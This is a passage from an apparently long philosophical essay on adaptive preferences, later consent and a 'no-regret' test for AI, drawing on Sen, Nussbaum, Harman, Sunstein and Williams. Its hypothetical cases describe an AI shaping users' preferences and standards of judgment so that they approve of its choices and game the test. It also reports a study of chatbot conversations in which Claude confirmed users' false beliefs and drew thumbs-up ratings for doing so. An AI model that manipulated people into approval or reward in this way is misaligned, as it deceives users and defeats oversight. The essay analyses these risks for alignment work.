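Elster admits a gap in his case against utilitarianism. Some of the frustration in y may come from unrealistic hopes of getting ahead, and a utilitarian could discount frustration that rests on mistaken beliefs. Designers could correct the no-regret test similarly by using informed rankings. But people in y with no illusions about their prospects could still prefer z, and their society would then fail the test because they had learned to want something better.

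### Pleasure in small mercies

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty and to inequality within families. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) observes that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or resigned to their fate. It then makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies, and to limit their desires to what seems feasible because this saves them from disappointment. But an underfed and overworked person is still badly off, even if they are cheerful about it.

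Sen's best-known evidence for this comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only about 2.5% of the widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect less, not because they were so much healthier. The figures alone can't establish this, because a widow who feels ill but sees no point in telling an interviewer would give the same answer as one who no longer notices that she is ill.

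Later data count against the idea as a general rule. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (2017) describes a view, partly influenced by Sen, that disadvantaged people in states such as Bihar tend not to notice their illnesses, while people in better-off places such as Kerala report more of them. It found only one published article that had tested this view on Indian household data. In that article, Subramanian and colleagues (2009) found that Indians with no schooling reported more ill health than the most educated did, as one would expect if people reported their health fairly accurately. Poor people's own reports are therefore useful evidence. Sen's objection to relying on satisfaction alone still stands, because it requires only that some deprived people are content.

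Sen prefers to begin with facts that don't depend on anyone's mood, such as how long people live and whether they get enough to eat. When he wrote, India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with about 106 in Europe and North America. He calculated that India would have had around 30 million more women at Africa's average ratio. A survey about regret can include only living people, so it would leave out these women, whom neglect had harmed most.

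He also explains how contentment can make inequality last. He models a household as a group whose members gain by cooperating but have conflicting interests in how to divide the gains. Other things being equal, a member who attaches less value to her own well-being gets a worse deal. That deal may include less schooling and less paid work, which weaken her position the next time the household divides its gains.

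An AI that used the no-regret test to distribute goods could repeat this pattern without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose one person needs ten units of some good to be free of regret, while another, after years of deprivation, needs two. An AI that keeps as much as possible for its other goals will give them exactly those amounts. Both will be content and neither can object under the test, although the AI has treated the second person worse because others treated her badly before.

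### What Nussbaum thinks people are owed

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum draws on interviews with women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their husbands to the police. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. She didn't protest, because she was sure nothing would change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Until the government started a consciousness-raising programme there, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and didn't consider themselves malnourished.

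These cases differ under the no-regret test. Vasanti thought the abuse was bad, so presumably she would always have ranked a marriage without it higher. If the designers could have provided a better life, her marriage fails the test as stated, even though she had stopped hoping for anything else. Jayamma may be similar. Someone who asked them only whether they had any complaints could easily have missed this. The women in Andhra Pradesh are harder to classify, because they seem to have had no idea of the life they were missing.

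The programme made those women less content. They began protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. An optimizer designed to keep regret low would have a reason to cancel the programme, at least if providing clean water cost more than leaving the women uninformed. The programme was also a deliberate attempt to change what people wanted, so anyone who objects to all preference shaping has to object to it too, though I expect most people would rather object to leaving the women as they were.

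Nussbaum places her own view between two extremes. Subjective welfarism gives all existing preferences equal standing in politics, so a subjective welfarist cannot criticize Jayamma's wages if Jayamma accepts them. What Nussbaum calls Platonism treats what people want as basically irrelevant to what is good, and so ignores what they have learned from experience.

Her alternative is a list of central capabilities, the things that people should be able to do and be. The list includes living a life of normal length, being healthy, being safe from violence, imagining and thinking, forming attachments, planning one's own life, playing, and having some control over one's political and material surroundings. A government owes its citizens these capabilities whether or not they ask for them, but people may decline to use them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*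 uses fasting to illustrate why having options matters. A person who is fasting may be as poorly nourished as a person who is starving, but only the one fasting could eat.

Critics have asked what entitles Nussbaum to tell women that their preferences are mistaken. She answers that tradition and intimidation can undermine people's desire even for basic liberties, so a politics that never questions existing desires may serve democracy badly. She also gives desire a limited supporting role, pointing out that the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and wouldn't choose to go back. It is a further question whether an intervention can be justified by approval it helped to produce. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar criticizes Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. That worry is particularly serious if a few AI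 designers will write the list.

A capabilities list would add a requirement to the no-regret test that an AI couldn't meet by changing people's preferences. An AI that had to protect bodily integrity, for example, couldn't do so by persuading people like Vasanti to accept beatings. But designers would again have to write down in advance what matters, which the no-regret test was supposed to spare them. This is less risky than writing a complete list of human values, because a capabilities list sets a minimum and leaves the rest to people's choices. An optimizer could still shape any preference that the list doesn't cover. It could also respect every capability while ensuring that nobody wants to use some of them. For example, it could make a woman content to stay with an abusive husband even though she is able to leave him.

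### Freedom and the loss of desires

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, noticed a similar problem with defining freedom as being able to do what one wants. Under that definition, a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them to lose the desires he has decided not to satisfy. Berlin thought this absurd and concluded that a person's freedom depends on which doors are open to them, including doors they don't want to go through.

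An AI that prevents regret by changing what people want resembles Berlin's ruler, who tries to make people "free" by removing their desires. Losing a desire doesn't make people free, but it does remove their regret at not satisfying it. If an AI takes away both an option and the desire for it, people have fewer options but no complaint. If freedom matters apart from satisfaction, the no-regret test can't protect it.

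Elster accepts Berlin's point about conditioning, but thinks Berlin fails to distinguish it from deliberate self-training. In Elster's view, a person who deliberately trains himself to want only what he can have, as a Stoic would, has as good a claim to be free as anyone. Elster proposes that a person's freedom grows with the number and importance of the things they want to do, are free to do and are free not to do. By this measure, Berlin's ruler doesn't make his subjects freer, because he removes only their desires for things they weren't free to do, which never counted toward their freedom.

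Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which sees freedom as not living at another person's mercy, takes Berlin's argument further. If I can go through door A or door B, but a doorkeeper has the power to close B and is inclined to use it, Berlin would say I am not free to choose between them, even if I want A. If the doorkeeper instead takes a liking to me and leaves both doors open, Berlin's view implies that I am free. Pettit objects that I could then free myself by flattering the doorkeeper, which seems no better than freeing myself by giving up a desire. He concludes that freedom requires both that the doors be open and that no doorkeeper have the power to close them.

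This standard is demanding, because a superintelligence with the power to remove people's options would fail it even if it never removed any and never changed anyone's preferences. People who think only actual or probable interference matters will find it excessive, as will those who think a powerful AI with good goals is the best we can hope for. But people whose options depend on another's permission do have a reason to want whatever they will be allowed to have. This kind of dependence could produce adaptive preferences even if the AI didn't try to.

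### When adapting is reasonable

Much adaptation is harmless. A child who will never be tall enough for professional basketball does well to lose interest in it. Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, rejects Elster's claim that adjusting one's desires to what is possible basically conflicts with being autonomous and rational. Elster does leave room for deliberate adjustment, so they disagree mainly about changes that people don't plan. If a preference changed in this way were our own only when we had planned the change, very few of our preferences would be our own.

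Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more directly, arguing that many of those other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth acting on. People's tastes in food and choice of career depend a great deal on what was available, and we don't usually think worse of those preferences for it. In his view, an adaptive preference gives a person a reason to act, as other preferences do, unless something defeats that reason. He separates the good ones from the bad roughly by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Some critics reply that people who lower their aspirations to avoid frustration may waste their talents. Bruckner resists this because it stops people from deciding for themselves how to live.

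Serene Khader, who has written on adaptive preferences and women's empowerment, worries that people easily move from saying that a woman's preferences reflect deprivation to treating her as incapable of judging her own life. A woman who eats less than her husband may know that it harms her health, and may have decided that keeping his goodwill is worth it because she has nowhere else to live. In that case, she is judging soundly among terrible options. Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preferences for those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up under better ones. She wants development workers to identify these by deliberating with the people concerned.

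This warning also applies to designers. If they respond to the danger of regret prevention by ignoring contented people, they will overrule many who understand their own situation better than any outsider does. The woman who eats less would tell them, if they asked, that she would rather have both food and a secure home. They could learn more by asking her to rank a wide range of options, including ones she thinks impossible, than by asking whether she is satisfied.

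Disabled people have especially good reason to distrust talk of adaptive preferences. Many say they are satisfied with their lives, and non-disabled people often explain this away as making the best of a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes replies that this explanation is circular, because we call contentment adaptive when we already believe the person's condition is bad for them. The label therefore can't be evidence that the condition is bad. Elster's distinctions give her some support, since he gives more weight to preferences that come from experience of both sides. People who became disabled as adults have lived with and without a disability, so their satisfaction may reflect what they have learned.

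The debate is awkward for Nussbaum, because a list that includes certain physical or mental abilities seems to imply that people who lack them are deprived, whatever they say. Her supporters can answer that the list concerns what society owes people, such as wheelchair access and medical care, and that people can judge for themselves how well their lives are going. That answer works badly for a capability that no amount of help could give a particular person.

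Contentment with limited options can therefore be a symptom of injustice, a sensible compromise or an accurate judgment that one's life is good, and people may end up ranking their options the same way in all three cases. It would be convenient if Bruckner's test could distinguish these cases, because it relies on people's own judgment and doesn't require a list of what makes a life good.

### When the AI can also shape the appraisal

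The appraisal test works quite well on the fox, who changed his mind without noticing. If someone explained that he began to find the grapes sour just when he gave up trying to reach them, he might well disown the new preference. He could do this because the process that changed his taste for grapes left intact the standards by which he judges his tastes.

An AI can change those standards. Alice, whose AI assistant soothed her into a diet of fast food, ends up endorsing what it did. She might change her mind if she learned that its training had rewarded it for her satisfaction, so the appraisal test can catch influence that depends on people not knowing about it. But the test also gives the AI a reason to influence her more thoroughly. If it convinced Alice that worrying about one's health is a sort of vanity, and that a good assistant should cure people of it, she could learn how it was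 trained and what it did to her, and still approve.

Bruckner wrote about ordinary people and had no reason to plan for this. He acknowledges that the notion of reflective endorsement needs more work, because people can endorse inconsistent preferences after thinking about them, and requiring them to know everything relevant would ask too much. More information and better reasoning would help with those difficulties, but they wouldn't help Alice, who may know all the facts and make no mistakes in logic. Kanwal and Tran's condition of "reflective endorsement" has the same weakness unless something else in their design prevents manipulation, because it relies on the preferences people hold at the end.

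Adding another level doesn't solve the problem. Designers might ask whether Alice approves of the standards by which she judges her diet, but an AI that can change her standards may be able to change her opinion of them too. Elster similarly noted, in discussing character planning, that even a person's wishes about their own wishes can lack autonomy, as with someone addicted to willpower. Each extra level probably makes the AI's task harder, but it also means that the plans that still pass are the ones that change people most completely.

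Designers could avoid this by using the person's own appraisal from before the AI had any influence on them. That would work well for Alice, because she had asked for help to live more healthily. But when Vasanti still thought abuse was part of a woman's lot, she might have told an AI to leave her marriage alone.

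## When approval after the fact justifies a change

Vasanti came to see her abusive marriage as something she could leave, and Alice came to see her fast-food diet as nothing to worry about. Both would presumably stand by their new views. Most people would trust Vasanti's later judgment and distrust Alice's, so later approval seems to count for more in some cases than in others.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

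People often use the approval they expect to feel later to decide what to do now. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, recalls an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she doesn't mean a pleasant feeling. She means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, which is close to what the no-regret test measures. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

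1. If I make this choice, I will later prefer to have made it.
2. That preference will be reasonable, and won't come from misleading evidence.
3. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, and I will be no worse placed then to know the facts or judge what matters, I should prefer it now.
4. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
5. So I should make it.

The second premise rules out some crude cases. A drug might make someone happy with choices that are ruining her life, and misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a wasted expedition led to a great discovery. Their gladness is no reason to take the drug or go on the expedition.

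Harman argues against the third premise, which she calls "Reflection for Desires". It is appealing partly because it resembles a principle about belief. If I know I will have good evidence tomorrow for some conclusion, I should arguably accept it today. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change, so a better-informed future self is a sort of expert. The third premise treats a person's future desires as expert in the same way.

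Her clearest counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl deciding whether to conceive a child. The girl knows that a baby would make it much harder to get a good education, and that she would be a better mother when older. She also knows that she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited, but she still shouldn't conceive now.

The mother the girl would become can admit that waiting would have been better overall. But she loves this particular child, who would not exist if she had waited, and her love makes it reasonable to prefer the life she has. The girl doesn't have that reason, because there is no child yet for her to love. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable without being for what is best, even by standards the person herself should accept. A person can reasonably be glad of an outcome that she had decisive reason not to choose.

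Harman argues similarly about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. They may later love the deaf adult their child has become and be glad they refused the implant, but they don't yet love that adult when they choose. This example is more contentious because Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people deny. Her case against the third premise doesn't depend on that claim, because the example of the teenage mother is enough.

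These cases are a problem for the no-regret test even if nobody manipulates anyone. A superintelligence's goal would affect which children are born, so many parents would eventually have children who would not have existed under any other goal. Those parents could reasonably not wish it had been given another goal, even if life would have been much better under it. A mediocre goal could therefore pass the test largely because people love their children.

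The reasoning can also support two incompatible choices. If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that instead. Harman thinks waiting is so much better that it would be unreasonable for the girl to conceive now, even though she would be glad either way.

People also shouldn't simply make the choice they would be gladder about. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with a prudent decision. She would approve more strongly of the worse choice, so an AI that maximised her final approval would make that choice for her.

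### When later approval is evidence

Harman thinks we should still listen to our future selves in some cases. In her example, working on the paper would make things go better, which explains both why she should work on it and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is therefore evidence about what she should do, though it isn't what makes the choice right. Gladness isn't good evidence when it comes from something else, such as attachment to a person or an inability to identify with whoever one would otherwise have become.

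Some simple arithmetic shows what happens when an AI supplies the gladness. Suppose a decision is as likely to be good as bad, and that people come to approve of 90% of good decisions and 30% of bad ones. The odds that a decision is good, once people approve of it, are

(prior odds) × P(approval | good) ÷ P(approval | bad) = 1 × 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3.

So approval makes it three times as likely that the decision was good as that it was bad. If an AI gets people to approve of 90% of the bad decisions as well, the ratio falls to 1 and approval is no longer evidence either way. Alice's assistant may have treated her well, but we would need some reason other than her approval to believe it.

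Harman also discusses a simpler rule, which the philosopher Caspar Hare urged her to consider. Under this rule, a future preference can't justify a choice if the person will have the preference only because they made the choice. That would rule out appeals to later approval in the teenage mother's case and for most preference-shaping AIs. Harman doubts that the rule explains every bad case, though her objection depends on a kind of reasonable aversion that she isn't sure exists. A more practical problem is that the rule would also discount an adult's gratitude for having been taught to love books.

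### Happy either way

Governments face a version of this problem when they try to influence citizens' choices. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. They argue that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

The standard works well when people already know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the example of a man with heart disease who keeps forgetting his medicine and is glad when his doctor sends him reminders. He is much like Fred, who wanted the diamond all along. Sunstein's harder example is a woman whose default health plan is cheap but has thin coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that one and wanted to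 keep it.

Sunstein accepts that both defaults meet the standard, and that somebody has to ask directly which plan would be better for her. He still finds the standard useful because it rules out whatever people dislike once they have it. This seems right for nudges, which are fairly weak. A cafeteria can put salads where people see them first, but some customers will still dislike salad. If an AI could also make those customers like salad, the standard might rule out very little. Sunstein is aware of the danger and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

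Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, reach a similar conclusion about transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these teach a person something they could learn in no other way and change their core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time is an example. Paul and Sunstein say that because people might be happy whichever way they choose, people's own judgment doesn't settle what a policymaker should do. Facts about welfare might settle it, although two very different lives may be hard to measure on one scale.

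*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) shows that asking people before the change as well as after it isn't enough to fix the test. Pettigrew imagines someone deciding whether to adopt a child, and gives numbers for how much they would value life with and without the child at different times.

| When the person judges | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
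| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

As in Bykvist's stable-preference case, the no-regret test picks the life that the person would value less while leading it. Asking them beforehand doesn't help, because they prefer being a parent then too. Pettigrew thinks they would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

Pettigrew's solution is to score each life by a weighted average of how highly a person's earlier and later selves value it. If the present self gets three-quarters of the weight, becoming a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and staying child-free scores 120. He allows a nudge only if the option it leads to has the higher average under both the weights the person uses beforehand and those they use afterwards.

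This handles the unhappy parent well, but an AI could exploit it. In Pettigrew's second case, a person initially values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, then values parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, so he would let a government nudge this person into adopting against their present preference. Any later value above 24 would have been enough to justify the nudge in advance. An AI that could produce as much enthusiasm as it liked could reach that threshold for almost anything. Pettigrew does let people ignore a self whose values are morally abhorrent. He could extend the exception to selves that someone has manufactured, but he would then need a way to recognise them.

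### Consent given afterwards

Approving of an outcome isn't the same as consenting to what someone did to bring it about. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), Rosemary Carter defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes coercively with a person mainly to protect or promote that person's welfare. She argues that actual consent can justify such an act, whether given before or afterwards.

John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge supports the view that approval after the fact can justify a change. A man is about to step onto the bridge, and a passer-by who has no time to warn him pulls him back. The man will almost certainly not mind once he learns that the bridge is unsafe.

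Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to defend Carter's much-criticized idea. Chwang first distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a gang knocks you out and you miss a flight, and the plane then explodes. You will be very glad you weren't on it, but you can still press charges. Consenting afterwards, in Chwang's sense, means giving up your claim against the gang. Alice could likewise be glad of her easier life and still have a complaint about how her assistant treated her. The no-regret test would miss that complaint if she preferred her life to every alternative.

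The man at the bridge also shows that later consent may not be what justifies the rescue. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, a discussion of Mill, argues that even if the man condemned the rescue, pulling him back would still have been right, so long as nobody knew beforehand that he would object, though it would be wrong to interfere again. On this view, his consent mostly confirms that the passer-by guessed correctly what he wanted.

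Cases are harder when the intervention itself causes the consent. A scientist might brainwash strangers so that they later consent to whatever he did to them. Chwang replies that brainwashing can also produce consent in advance, and nobody concludes from this that advance consent is worthless. If the strangers objected before the scientist brainwashed them, Chwang thinks that objection should count for more than their later consent. Some people, such as children raised in a cult, never had an earlier opinion. Chwang rejects their consent if its cause bypassed their reasoning, but he admits that he leaves this distinction vague.

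Chwang is right that manufactured consent is a problem whether it comes before or after the change. But an AI that needs permission first must leave people alone until they agree, so manipulating them into agreeing is already something they didn't permit. If the AI needs permission only afterwards, it can act at once and use the same action to produce the consent.

Chwang also discusses a man who has sex with women who refuse, expecting them not to mind later. He accepts that this is still rape, and argues that sexual matters need special rules under which a refusal outweighs consent at another time. He doesn't extend these rules to changes in people's values, though he reasonably could, since few things are more personal than what one cares about.

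### Acceptance that power produces

The philosopher Bernard Williams addresses the same difficulty in politics in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He argues that a state must be able to justify its power to everyone it coerces, or its rule is merely successful domination. But rulers can drill people into accepting a justification, so Williams proposes the critical theory principle, under which acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified. He thinks the principle is sound, and that the hard part is deciding what "produced by" means.

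*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) draws on an earlier book by Williams to explain the reasoning. People might accept that their society is just on the word of their instructors, and trust the instructors because that society gives them authority. Their acceptance is circular, and if they look for an independent way to check what they learned, they find none. Alice is in much the same position if she judges her assistant by standards she got from it.

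The principle only removes a reason to think an arrangement is justified. Bridges need repairs even if people believe this because the state taught it to them as children. Likewise, discounting people's approval of an AI leaves open whether the AI did them good.

Williams was writing about coercion, and Alice's assistant never threatened her. He counted indoctrination as coercive, and Aytac suggests that this can fit a narrow definition of coercion because a state may have to force children to attend the schools that indoctrinate them. But an AI that people use by choice may not rely on force, so to apply the principle to such an AI, designers would have to extend the principle from coercion to influence more generally.

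Aytac thinks the principle is already too broad. Suppose a state uses its power against some outside group, and citizens who identify with the rulers accept the state's justification out of group loyalty. The state's power has produced their acceptance without anybody coercing them, and Aytac wants to narrow the principle so that it doesn't class these citizens as dominated. He may be right about domination, but the designers of an AI need the broad version because they want to know whether approval is a good reason to think a choice was acceptable. Approval given out of group loyalty is a poor reason, whether or not the people giving it are dominated.

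The wide version, under which any influence on a person's opinions disqualifies their approval, would exclude too many people. A superintelligence would help form nearly everybody's opinions, so almost nobody's approval would soon count. The same rule would disqualify most adults who support compulsory schooling, since school helped form their views.

Williams's earlier book has a more careful formulation, about people who discover that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim. Literate adults would pass this test because they can point out that they read medicine labels and contracts. Unfortunately, Alice would also pass with little difficulty, because she can mention the pleasure of fast food and the misery of dieting, both of which are real. If the test rules out only acceptance that has no other basis, an AI can get around it by giving people a few good reasons.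 A test that falls between "sole" and "any" requires somebody to judge whether those reasons would be enough without the AI's influence.

### The case for trusting changed judges

There is a strong argument for counting approval given after a change. Many of the best changes in people's lives also change how they judge those lives, and it would be perverse to ignore everyone who has been through one. For example, a person who can't read doesn't know what she is missing. If her approval stops counting once she learns, only the people who know least about literacy get to decide whether it is worth having.

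Upbringing is the most general example. Parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they will later judge those restrictions. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Chwang credits with first suggesting later consent, described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will come to see its wisdom. If we dismissed all approval that depended on upbringing, hardly any adult could say that her parents had raised her well.

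Parents can't be sure their children will later approve of how they were raised. Children also learn from friends, teachers and strangers, and quite a few grow up to reject what their parents taught. A grown child's approval counts for something because she could have disapproved. An AI that controlled most of what people read and whom they met would be much less likely to meet with disapproval, so their approval would count for less.

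Treating an addiction is different because the person may already have wanted the change. Sunstein describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started but can't stop. His government puts graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Ted can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad. He wanted cigarettes, but he also wanted not to want them. The second want is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Because of it, Ted can approve of the change from the start, even though it alters what he wants from day to day.

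Such wishes seem to be common. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control problem, large or small, 70% said they did and 22% said they didn't. Matija Franklin and colleagues, who write about AI and preference change, distinguish permissible change from manipulation and urge researchers to pay attention to meta-preferences. Considering meta-preferences is a promising way to tell Ted from Bob, whose natural self never wants to see conspiracy theories. It helps less with changes that people have never thought about, and an AI may be able to influence meta-preferences too.

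Parenthood and education often change people in ways they can't clearly picture in advance, so they may have no definite wish for the result. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that they can still rationally pursue such a change, a process she calls aspiration. Someone might take a class in classical music because she suspects the music has value she can't yet hear. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she only partly grasps. If she comes to love the music, she has achieved something she was trying to do, and her earlier self shares in the approval. By contrast, Harman's teenage mother needn't have been trying to acquire any new value.

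Aspiration explains why it can be reasonable to trust someone's judgment after their preferences have changed, without implying that every change is fine. But it leaves out many cases. Many children, for example, learn to read because a teacher tells them to, with no inkling of what books are like. An AI could also create the inkling itself, by persuading Bob that conspiracy theories have a depth he hasn't yet grasped and then leaving him to study them on his own.

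Nora Ammann applies these ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, where she argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change happens, not by whether the new values are good. In one of her examples, a man who suspects that he is missing something in jazz spends weeks listening until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The man's change is more legitimate because he directed the process and could have stopped at any point, which the woman largely couldn't. Ammann places a third person, whose recommender system keeps playing him jazz videos, somewhere between these two. She offers her account as a starting point.

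Her concern about preventing change matters as much here as her concern about causing it. An AI that froze everyone's preferences might have kept Vasanti from ever leaving her husband, even though it would not have manipulated anyone into new preferences.

### Five marks of an acceptable change

These arguments suggest several features that might mark a change as acceptable, and we can test them on three cases. A teacher teaches a five-year-old to read. A clinic treats a smoker who wants to quit. An AI assistant answers a woman's questions so quickly and soothingly that she gradually stops wondering about anything. She is content, and when someone asks, she says she doesn't miss wondering.

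| Mark | Teaching a child to read | Treating a willing smoker | An AI that dulls curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Missing, or barely informed | Present | The AI may be able to get it |
| Openness about the method | Open to parents, mostly lost on the child | Present | The AI could provide it |
| Accurate beliefs | Improves them | Present | Possible, though she learns less |
| Continued ability to reconsider | Stronger | Usually stronger | Weaker in practice |
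| Approval that does not depend on the change | Partly missing | Present | Mostly missing |

Requiring prior consent works well for the smoker but not for the child, who can't understand what she would be agreeing to. We could let parents consent for children, but adults also undergo changes they can't picture beforehand. Relying on consent can also justify too many changes. The woman might have told her assistant that she worries too much and would like a quieter mind. It would be a stretch to read that reasonable request as agreement to lose her curiosity. Even a clear agreement might be a mistake if she had no idea how much of her life depended on being curious.

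If the assistant were open about its method, she would at least have a chance to object, and secrecy is a bad sign in someone who claims to be helping. But disclosure protects people who still care enough to act on it. An AI could tell her exactly what it was doing, explain that incurious people are calmer, and continue because she didn't mind. Harmless influence can also depend on people not noticing it. Pettigrew mentions that some diners might avoid the healthy dish at the top of a menu if they knew why it was there. He would ask what they would say if they knew. That works for menus, but the AI's designers would have to guess the answer.

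Requiring accurate beliefs would rule out the case of Harman's deluded explorer, but it would do little for the woman who has stopped wondering. She has only lost the habit of finding out more, so everything she believes may still be true. Designers could require her to know everything relevant to the change, but she might learn all of it and find none of it interesting. People can also use true information to push someone, by choosing to present it vividly. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings, which may have been accurate, made him stop. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it.

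A continued ability to reconsider separates the three cases better than the other marks do. Reading gives the child access to arguments against her own teachers, and the former smoker can think about cigarettes without craving one. This mark shouldn't require that a change be reversible, since hardly anyone can unlearn reading, and parents can't go back to being childless. Nor should it require that every temptation stay within reach. A recovering alcoholic may ask a friend to lock up the drink because he doesn't trust himself to reconsider late at night.

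The problem in the AI's case is hard to detect because the woman's reasoning may be intact. She could still evaluate an argument if somebody made her read it, but she has lost the impulse to look for one. Reasoning problems would not reveal this loss. A better test would be to watch whether she ever asks an unprompted question or takes an interest in evidence that she might have been better off before the change.

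Approval that doesn't depend on the change is the mark closest to Williams's principle. The smoker has it, because he wanted to quit before anyone treated him. The child's later love of novels depends entirely on learning to read, so a strict version of the mark would exclude it. A looser version requires only that the changed person can give reasons that someone who hasn't changed would also recognise. A literate adult can explain to a person who can't read why being able to read a contract is useful. That explanation covers some of the value of literacy, though probably not what she loves most about it.

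Under the looser version, the woman with the AI can also give a reason for approving of her change. She is calmer than she was, and a curious person can see the appeal of being calm. Whether calm is worth the loss of curiosity depends on what makes a life go well, and her approval can't settle that if the AI has determined how she weighs the two. Similarly, Sunstein has to ask about welfare directly in the case of his health plans, and Harman relies on a judgment that the girl's life will go much better if she waits.

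An AI required to satisfy all five marks would refuse to teach a five-year-old to read. If designers required any three, an optimizer could dull somebody's curiosity while satisfying the three easiest marks, which the table suggests would be consent, openness and accurate beliefs. Designers would do better to treat a missing mark as a reason for suspicion, and to make the ability to reconsider the hardest mark to trade away. People who keep that ability, and some inclination to use it, have a chance of noticing where the other four marks went wrong.

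## What studies show about AI influence and users' regret

Bob and Alice are imaginary, so it was easy to stipulate that they end up approving of what an AI did to them, but researchers have to find out whether real users would. Preventing regret will be hard if people usually notice an AI's influence and later object to it. Otherwise, an AI may pass the no-regret test easily. Nobody has run the test itself, but several recent studies compare how AI systems influence people with how those people evaluate the experience.

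### Regret in 1.5 million conversations

The largest of these studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a validation set, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, though that is a generous tolerance with only four levels.

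The ratings measure "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" and said the user must leave, or it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript.

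Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

To see whether users minded, the researchers examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an AI on such ratings alone would be close to optimizing the final-reward objective, and would create some incentive to produce more of these conversations.

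The ratings are limited evidence because users who rate conversations aren't typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Some may have wanted someone else to decide for them. Developers also don't train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 risky prompts. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

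A thumbs-up also records approval at the time, whereas regret comes later. So the researchers looked within each conversation for signs that the harm had actually happened. The table shows what evidence they required, how often they found it, and how users rated such conversations in the separate sample.

| Kind of harm | Main evidence required | Share of the 1.5 million conversations | Thumbs-up rate |
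|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | The user adopts a false belief because of the AI, or acts on one | 0.048% | Above average |
| Distorted value judgment | The user adopts a value because of the AI, and later regrets or disowns it | None found | Well below average |
| Distorted action | The user acts because of the AI, and regrets it or sees that it wasn't their own judgment | 0.018% | Well below average |

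Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them and expressed no regret, although some had lost money or ended relationships as a result. Users who had sent messages written by Claude often expressed regret and felt that the words weren't really theirs. People seem to notice distorted actions more readily than false beliefs, but the study's method of counting could produce this pattern by itself.

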